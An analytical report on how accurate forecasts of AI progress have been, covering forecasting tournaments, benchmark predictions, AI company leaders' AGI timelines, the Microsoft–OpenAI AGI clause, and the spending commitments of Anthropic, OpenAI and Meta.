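The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and requiring probabilities. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that happened.

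| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

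A better model raises every score at once, so the four results in the table are not independent. If they were, multiplying each group's four probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 500 for experts. If the results always came together, the chance could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3 percent for superforecasters and 8.6 percent for experts. Each group's joint probability lies between these limits. The table therefore records something closer to one large surprise than four separate ones, though the surprise is large even at the upper limits.

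The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about clean energy, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their errors on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

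Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual was no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Those formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat the formula that extended the trend.

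### Forecasts for 2025

A group that expected much faster AI progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress through 2025, and just over 400 did. Most had some background in AI, usually five years or less, and they typically found the survey through X or the site's newsletter. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

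| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
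| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were nearly perfect, one was 7 points too high, and two were 13 and 20 points too low, so the usual summary that forecasters got the benchmarks about right is a little generous. Many forecasters also had a head start, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent while the survey was open, and about two-thirds of the participants answered after that. Still, the forecasts missed in both directions, which was not true in the persuasion tournament.

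The revenue miss is more striking because the forecasters already expected AI to advance quickly. Part of the error came from the $4.7 billion starting figure, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December, the three companies' true total was closer to $6.4 billion. Many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is more than a third too low.

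Public concern changed much less than the forecasters expected. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological, chemical and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. They predicted test scores better than they predicted how companies and the public would respond to the technology.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contained enough numbers for a similar check. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that on quantitative measures the world had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Progress fell most clearly short on SWE-Bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 and the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.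 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that agents would be impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and already useful to programmers. The race between companies was closer than predicted, with the leader at most two months ahead instead of three to nine.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions can choose how to combine the results. Counting each of the 15 quantitative predictions equally would have put progress at a mean of 75 percent of the predicted pace and a median of 84 percent. The pair instead averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and this gave a less flattering result. Their grade for time horizons depended on which version of the forecast they used. AI kept up with the trajectory from their April 2025 model but moved at only two-thirds of the pace shown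 in their originally published graph, which contained an error.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those points would come about 32 and 51 months after publication, in late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. But the pace did not stay at 65 percent. By November 2026 the same group thought AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario, so a year's average was a poor guide even to the following year.

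Other scorecards are harder to learn from. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits (48 percent), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can't tell whether that hit rate is good, because the predictions had no probabilities and an author can raise the rate by making safer predictions. One reader's two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, lists three major predictions as on track, four as undecided and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

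### The Riemann hypothesis

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In 2025 the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median estimate of 60 percent by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81 percent and a quarter below 30 percent. For 2030, the median was about 20 percent among both experts and superforecasters.

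About a year later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge developed the proof with Claude in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

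The panel's forecast may still be scored as wrong in the other direction, because the question counts a problem as solved only if the Clay institute recognizes the solution. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, two more years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the prize in 2010. A similar delay for the Riemann hypothesis would last until about 2033, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted the mathematics would then lose points on the 2030 question.

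Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, noticed the two-year rule and gave 2 percent for 2027. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert gave 10 percent for that year, which suggests that many had not read the rules. For 2030 Mayland gave 40 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that a solution might be eighteen months away. If the institute recognizes a solution by then, the result will favor Mayland's forecast over the median by a factor of two, which is modest evidence of better judgment.

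Errors in forecasts made closer to the event are harder to blame on technicalities. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that any additional one would be solved by the end of the year. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, in Hindustan Times, reports that only a month before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might achieve it by 2050.

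Experts also underestimated progress on hard programming problems. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing. The score is noisy because it represents only five problems out of 15, as a reader pointed out beneath the post. Earlier models had between them already solved three.

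### From next year's scores to distant dates

An event given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecast was bad. A run of misses in the same direction is more worrying, and it has two possible explanations. Forecasters may have made a single mistake, underestimating AI progress between 2022 and 2026, which affected every question because AI abilities rise together. In that case, they might overestimate progress over the next few years. Or their usual method may suit AI badly. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. But people had solved only one Millennium problem in the 25 years since 2000, and that rate was no guide to what AI could solve. The two explanations call for different corrections, and I can't see how the existing data would settle which is right.

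People who forecast AI accurately in the short term are not necessarily reliable guides to 2045. In the persuasion tournament, the correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people with early timelines were about as accurate as those with late ones. The AI Futures Project remarks that, since the group was about right on benchmarks and its median date was 2030, one might naively conclude that human-level AI is on track for 2030. That conclusion assumes that benchmark scores measure progress toward such AI. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away, disagree largely over this assumption.

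Short-term results are evidence about a long-range forecast when the forecast implies that certain things will happen sooner. Someone who expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027 should also expect certain developments in 2026, and can lose credibility if they don't happen. Forecasts for 2060 imply little about the near term, so almost nothing that happens this year counts against them. The tournament's next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One of them depends on whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts gave a 9 percent chance.

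### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the coming months. They read the news, look up how often similar events have happened, and combine the answers of several models. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark.

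Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024 and came from individuals working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that update often. The systems may also be copying prediction markets. Some of the questions come from these markets, and one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat those prices. The market questions can therefore hardly separate skill from copying, for either the systems or the superforecasters.

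Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which it collects new human forecasts and hides them from the bots. The score is negative when a team of the ten best bots does worse than a team of ten professionals. The bots lost clearly in the second quarter of 2025, scoring −20. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that they scored −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September in the separate Metaculus Cup, which hundreds entered.

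Planners usually need conditional forecasts, such as how a law would change the risk of an accident, and these are harder for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such forecasts about a year before Astral Codex Ten described the work, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers there believe the systems have since improved but still trail top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are difficult to check because researchers can observe what happens with the law or without it, but not both. The institute is therefore testing the systems on Freeciv, a free strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

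Like people, AI systems have underestimated AI progress. The institute's researchers say that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow from that assumption.

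## What dates do the leaders of AI companies give, and how reliable are they?

Most heads of large AI companies expect AI at or above human level within about five years, while the typical expert in the largest surveys expects it around the middle of the century. Executives rarely give a probability with a date, and the milestone they predict often changes from one interview to the next, so their predictions are hard to judge for accuracy.

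| Speaker | Date said | Milestone | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | "Superintelligence" | "A few thousand days" (about 2030 to 2032) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | Probably before January 2029 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | A system he would consider AGI | End of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | 2026 at the earliest |
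| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Likely by mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling continues |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 50 percent chance by 2030 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | 2025 |
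| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight" |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | December 2024 | AGI | Five to seven years (2029 to 2031) |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | AI that does most white-collar tasks | 12 to 18 months (by August 2027) |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | June 2024 | AI 10,000 times smarter than people | Within ten years |
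| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | January 2025 | AGI | "Very, very soon" |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer |

### How the dates have moved

Musk has repeatedly postponed his date for AI that surpasses humans. In 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he expected AI to outdo any single person the next year, and late that year he again said it would happen by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. At Davos in January 2026 he said it would happen by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He has never named a test, but by moving the date he has in effect conceded that such AI did not arrive when he first predicted.

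Amodei's date has slipped too. In October 2024, his earliest date for powerful AI was about 15 months away. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if the scaling laws held "for only a year or two longer", which put the earliest date 12 months away. The wait had shortened by only about three months in 20 months. The later claim is stronger, though, because he used "likely" instead of the "could" of 2024.

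News reports tend to leave out the uncertainty in Amodei's forecasts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away but might also be considerably further off. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years.

Altman's dates have moved earlier, but his milestone has also changed. In August 2026 he said OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year, and Mark Chen, who runs the company's research, put it about 80 percent of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that no scale exists for measuring that percentage. On September 3 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing for GPT-6 Astra by welcoming reporters to the "AGI era" and said he personally thought the company had reached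 AGI.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company's GDPval test measures performance on such work in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that Astra's launch materials left out its GDPval score. A high score wouldn't have proved that Astra was AGI, because GDPval tests single tasks and a job goes on for months. Altman promised only a system that he would consider AGI, so no test result can show that he was wrong.

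Hassabis has changed his estimate least. He described DeepMind as a twenty-year project when it began in 2010. In July 2025 he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030, and he repeated that estimate at Davos six months later. Son's and Zuckerberg's predictions are too vague to score. Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, according to Hanna and Bender.

The doubters' predictions can be closer to the optimists' than their reputations suggest. Gizmodo counted Suleyman as a non-believer in late 2025 because he had called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". A few months later he told the Financial Times that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, one of the boldest predictions in the table. LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that today's language models cannot lead to human-level AI. Yet in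 2024 he remarked that his own estimate, several years if not a decade, was much the same as Altman's few thousand days. They differed over the chance that it would take far longer.

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic made the most specific of these predictions. Its March 2025 recommendations to the White House science office described "powerful AI" that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Amodei's fuller description, such an AI can do anything a remote worker can and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

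Anthropic was less clear about how likely it thought this was. In its announcement, it wrote "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and credited the forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay, but Amodei had written only that it could come as early as 2026. In the formal submission, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge" by late 2026 or early 2027, and also that someone will build powerful AI during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

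*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, set out a way to check Anthropic's prediction. It interprets Anthropic's "we expect" as about a 50 percent chance. It says powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work of a typical research company, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. By this test, the prediction was wrong if AI plainly can't do these things by the start of July 2027.

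July 2027 is late to find out whether the prediction is right, especially for anyone who would change their plans if it were. Redwood therefore used a compressed version of the *AI 2027* scenario to work backward from powerful AI in March 2027 to the progress people should see before then.

| Due | Speed of research engineers, compared with no AI | What AI does at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Completes most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
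| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Completes most tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Does virtually all AI research |

Redwood itself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row, and gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6 percent chance. Its main reason was METR's trend in time horizons, which implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete three-hour test tasks 80 percent of the time, far short of automating a profession. Redwood also expected the last skills AI would need to be rare in short tasks and hard to teach. Even engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only 70 percent, because so much else limits it.

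Progress since then has been faster than Redwood expected. A model that METR listed in May 2026 had reached an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours, about seven months early. The 70 percent figure matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's November report on Anthropic. By Redwood's conversion, a speed-up of that size corresponds to engineers working ten times as fast, which is beyond the September milestone. The conversion is a guess, though, and the true speed-up may be closer to 1.2-fold.

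The evidence on what AI can do alone suggests that progress has been slower than this path predicted. METR found that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers in the autumn, when it should have been close to replacing the engineers. At OpenAI, agents failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Although OpenAI is a different company, the path required AI to succeed at tasks that would take a person many months.

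Some of Amodei's other criteria for powerful AI are simpler to check, such as whether it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, but also says that AI remains remarkably bad at writing.

Amodei was right about the direction of change in a nearer-term prediction but wrong about its pace. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In June 2026 he wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Redwood thinks the share of code AI writes is a poor measure. When AI already wrote perhaps a majority of Anthropic's code, staff said it made them only 20 to 40 percent faster.

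Six percent now looks too low, but Anthropic's prediction still looks more likely to be wrong than right. Even the AI Futures Project, after shortening its forecasts, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a deadline six months later than Redwood's. A deliberate slowdown would lower the odds further. Amodei (2026) called for one in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoping to gain "an extra year or two".

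If powerful AI fails to arrive in time, that will be weaker evidence about the two forecasters than if it does arrive. Redwood gave it a 6 percent chance of arriving in time, and Anthropic, on Redwood's reading, gave it 50 percent. Its arrival would therefore favor Anthropic by a factor of more than eight (50 divided by 6), while its failure to arrive would favor Redwood by a factor of 1.9 (94 divided by 50).

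### Leaders and surveyed experts on equal terms

Comparisons between leaders and experts often treat answers to different questions as if they were comparable. Gizmodo, for example, compared the leaders' dates with the LEAP panel's figure of 23 percent for rapid progress by 2030, which was a predicted share of votes, not a probability.

The panel's spring 2026 definition of AGI is a fairer comparison with Anthropic's powerful AI because both leave out physical work. The panel's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, while Amodei's definition requires AI that is better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Anthropic's standard is higher in most respects, yet its date is more than twenty years earlier than the median expert's 2050. The panel also requires AGI to be on sale and win a majority vote, which could add a few years, but hardly twenty.

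In Altman's case, the different definitions could explain much more of the gap. Suppose that in 2027 AI outperforms people at 60 percent of all work, measured by economic value. That would meet the charter's definition, which requires only "most" such work. The panel's definition also includes the last few occupations, which might take until 2050, so Altman and the median expert could both be right.

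Hassabis largely agrees with forecasters who follow AI closely. He gives an even chance of AGI by 2030, only three years earlier than the 2033 date that Metaculus users and AI safety leaders gave in early 2026, and his definition of AGI is at least as demanding as theirs.

### Why leaders expect it sooner

Leaders may know something outsiders don't, because they see models before release. If so, colleagues who use the same models should give similar dates, and outsiders should reach similar dates once the models are released. Inside information clearly has some value, since forecasters shortened their timelines within days of METR publishing what it had learned at Anthropic. But Redwood knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though many there expected it only somewhat later.

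The head start that company leaders get from seeing unreleased models is also short. In August 2026 OpenAI showed a TIME journalist how 16 agents running on the unreleased Astra divided up a research-level mathematics problem, and it launched Astra about a week after the article appeared. The experts surveyed in spring 2026 had access to public models better than any Amodei could have seen when he made his prediction in 2024 and early 2025, and they still said 2050. Access to unreleased models can explain a difference of months, perhaps a year, but not decades.

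Critics prefer a financial explanation. Hanna and Bender argue that companies define AGI in whatever way suits their financial arrangements. If they are right, the earliest dates should come from people who are raising money, and leaders should become more cautious when bold predictions would lose them money. The first pattern partly holds. Musk, Altman, Amodei and Son have all depended on outside capital, while Hassabis, whose laboratory Google pays for, gives a later date. But Zuckerberg and Suleyman also work for very profitable companies, and seven men are too few to establish a pattern. Doubters have interests too. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, so he gains if investors lose faith in language models.

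OpenAI's contract with Microsoft provides a better test. Until April 2026, reaching AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, so the company had a financial reason to declare it early. Brockman made his announcement in September, when it no longer affected the payments. That counts against the crudest version of the theory but is consistent with a milder one, in which people speak more freely once nobody can hold them to a definition.

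People close to the companies mostly describe the beliefs as sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, warned that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Alberto Romero notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. Calling for a slowdown is an unusual way to attract investors to a fast-growing company, although a rule that binds every company would also protect whichever one is ahead. Sincere beliefs can also be biased, since people more easily believe what benefits them financially.

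Selection explains more than either of these. If people who expect human-level AI soon are the ones who start companies to build it, they should have held that view before there was any money in it. Several did, though of Shane Legg, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, only Legg left a clear forecast from before his company existed. He was predicting AGI in the late 2020s about a decade before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman wrote about superhuman machines in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he described the present moment as something he had been waiting for "my whole life". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic, which shows that he was concerned early but not that he expected an early date.

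People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to found AI companies, so founders as a group would tend to give early dates whether or not those dates are right. This selection effect can't explain why Musk keeps pushing his date back or why Altman's has moved closer.

### When a forecast becomes evidence

Until recently, an executive who gave a wrong date risked little more than embarrassment. That began to change when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. The filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors. Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

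The warning in Anthropic's S-1 is weak evidence of what the company believes. Investors can sue if a filing leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers advise including almost everything. The filing's tone is more informative. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company was playing the danger down and trying to sound as normal as possible. That would be strange if talk of extinction were mainly a way to raise money, because a prospectus is meant to attract investors.

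On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. They cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). A leader's prediction that superintelligence will arrive soon could help such plaintiffs, because it makes the danger seem more pressing.

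If leaders' statements follow their interests, those statements should now become more guarded. Altman's had not by December 1, when he told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) also quotes him forecasting that by the end of 2027, what people expect AI to do "will just have totally changed".

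## Do AI companies' spending, contracts and targets depend on superintelligence?

Most of the money that AI companies have committed makes sense only if AI sales keep growing, but it doesn't require superintelligence. Some plans also depend on AI speeding up AI research, which is a stronger condition but still falls short of superintelligence.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

On a livestream in autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected AI to be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. These targets are better evidence of a plan than most leaders' predictions, because OpenAI has said roughly what would count as meeting them. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled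 researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2028 system would also set its own research questions, though OpenAI says humans would still supervise it.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first target. The company's definition requires only that the system can do such tasks, not that it usually succeeds. OpenAI reported that in the months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In October, its agents still completed only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided.

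OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers giving agents different tasks. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of those to write code for serving models to users.

The 2028 target depends most on whether AI can supply ideas, and there is little evidence that it can. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports what OpenAI's researchers said about their two latest models. The pretraining team credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, but some of the team developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who handled later training and safety monitoring still credited people with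 all the ideas they named.

OpenAI spends heavily on these agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, though the company's own costs are presumably lower. Researchers seem to think the agents are worth it. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answers to two separate questions were 30 percent of their team's computing power and 40 percent of its staff. If those answers are even roughly right, OpenAI would keep spending even with no prospect of superintelligence. It would also keep the 2028 target, because a machine that did research cheaply would be worth building for the sake of ordinary products.

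A plan to build superintelligence probably needs an automated researcher. OpenAI is careful about saying whether it has such a plan. In September it said that progress toward safe recursive self-improvement was important for its mission, but admitted that it did not know how to get all the way there safely. In November it said that nobody should take its reports to mean that it intends to pursue full self-improvement. Both statements are consistent with OpenAI wanting the option but not having decided whether to use it.

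### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, made valuable rights depend on AGI. The contract licensed to Microsoft only the technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI. OpenAI's board could decide on its own that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then lose its claim to new models and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The clause was supposed to keep AGI out of the hands of a single corporation. Press reports in December 2024 said the companies had privately agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Because this test was financial, a system that did nothing but sell advertising very well could conceivably pass it.

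In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their partnership. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025) sets out the new terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud would last until AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the revenue sharing would also last until AGI.

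If OpenAI had declared AGI in January 2027, Microsoft would have had no right to the next model under the original contract. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights would not have changed until the panel agreed that AGI had been reached. Microsoft would then have lost its exclusivity, its share of revenue and up to four years of access to research methods, but it would have kept the models for another six years. If AGI never arrived, OpenAI would have continued to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue.

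Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on February 27, 2026, that the definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it were unchanged (reprinted in the programmer Simon Willison's history of the AGI clause). Two months later they amended the contract again. OpenAI may now sell all its services through any cloud provider, but its products still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft can't or won't support them (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue whether or not it reaches AGI.

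The two companies thus took AGI out of their main financial terms, and the partnership continued. Their business together had not depended on AGI, although the way they divided the money had. The change does not show that they had stopped expecting AGI, because companies have more reason to negotiate away a clause that might lead to a lawsuit next year than one about an event decades away.

### Laboratories named for superintelligence

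The October 2025 terms also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and in November it set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman. Meta had announced its own Superintelligence Labs in June. That month it also agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, in a deal that brought in Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new unit.

On an earnings call in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was building computing capacity early to be ready if superintelligence came soon. If it took longer, Meta would use the computers to improve its existing business, and in the worst case it would slow construction until that business needed all the capacity already built. Superintelligence is the best case in this plan, and advertising revenue covers the spending in the other cases. Meta could still waste a great deal of money, as it did on the metaverse,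 but it would not have to default on anything.

### Anthropic's $895 billion

Anthropic's commitments are more revealing because it has no advertising business to fall back on. In a securities filing for a planned public share sale, dated November 2, 2026, it disclosed that it had agreed to spend $895.4 billion. Almost all of this is for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and about $70 billion is due within twelve months. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

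The commitments come to about $90 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Revenue would have to grow by about a third just to pay these suppliers, before salaries and other expenses.

A better estimate allows for those other costs. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, so they must have gone from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. That is 56 percent of the $33.2 billion in revenue for the same months. If computing keeps the same share, Anthropic needs about $160 billion a year in revenue, or 2.4 times the current rate. Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter. At that pace Anthropic would reach $160 billion a year in about seven months, and at 10 percent a quarter it would take a little over two years.

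Under less generous assumptions, Anthropic would need more revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says that Anthropic plans to spend up to $150 billion more on Google's chips and over $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD, in deals without fixed dollar commitments. If it had to pay for everything within seven years, it would need about $270 billion a year in revenue. Microsoft's revenue was $282 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Reaching nearly that much would be extraordinary for a company founded in 2021, but Microsoft did it by selling software and cloud computing, without superintelligence.

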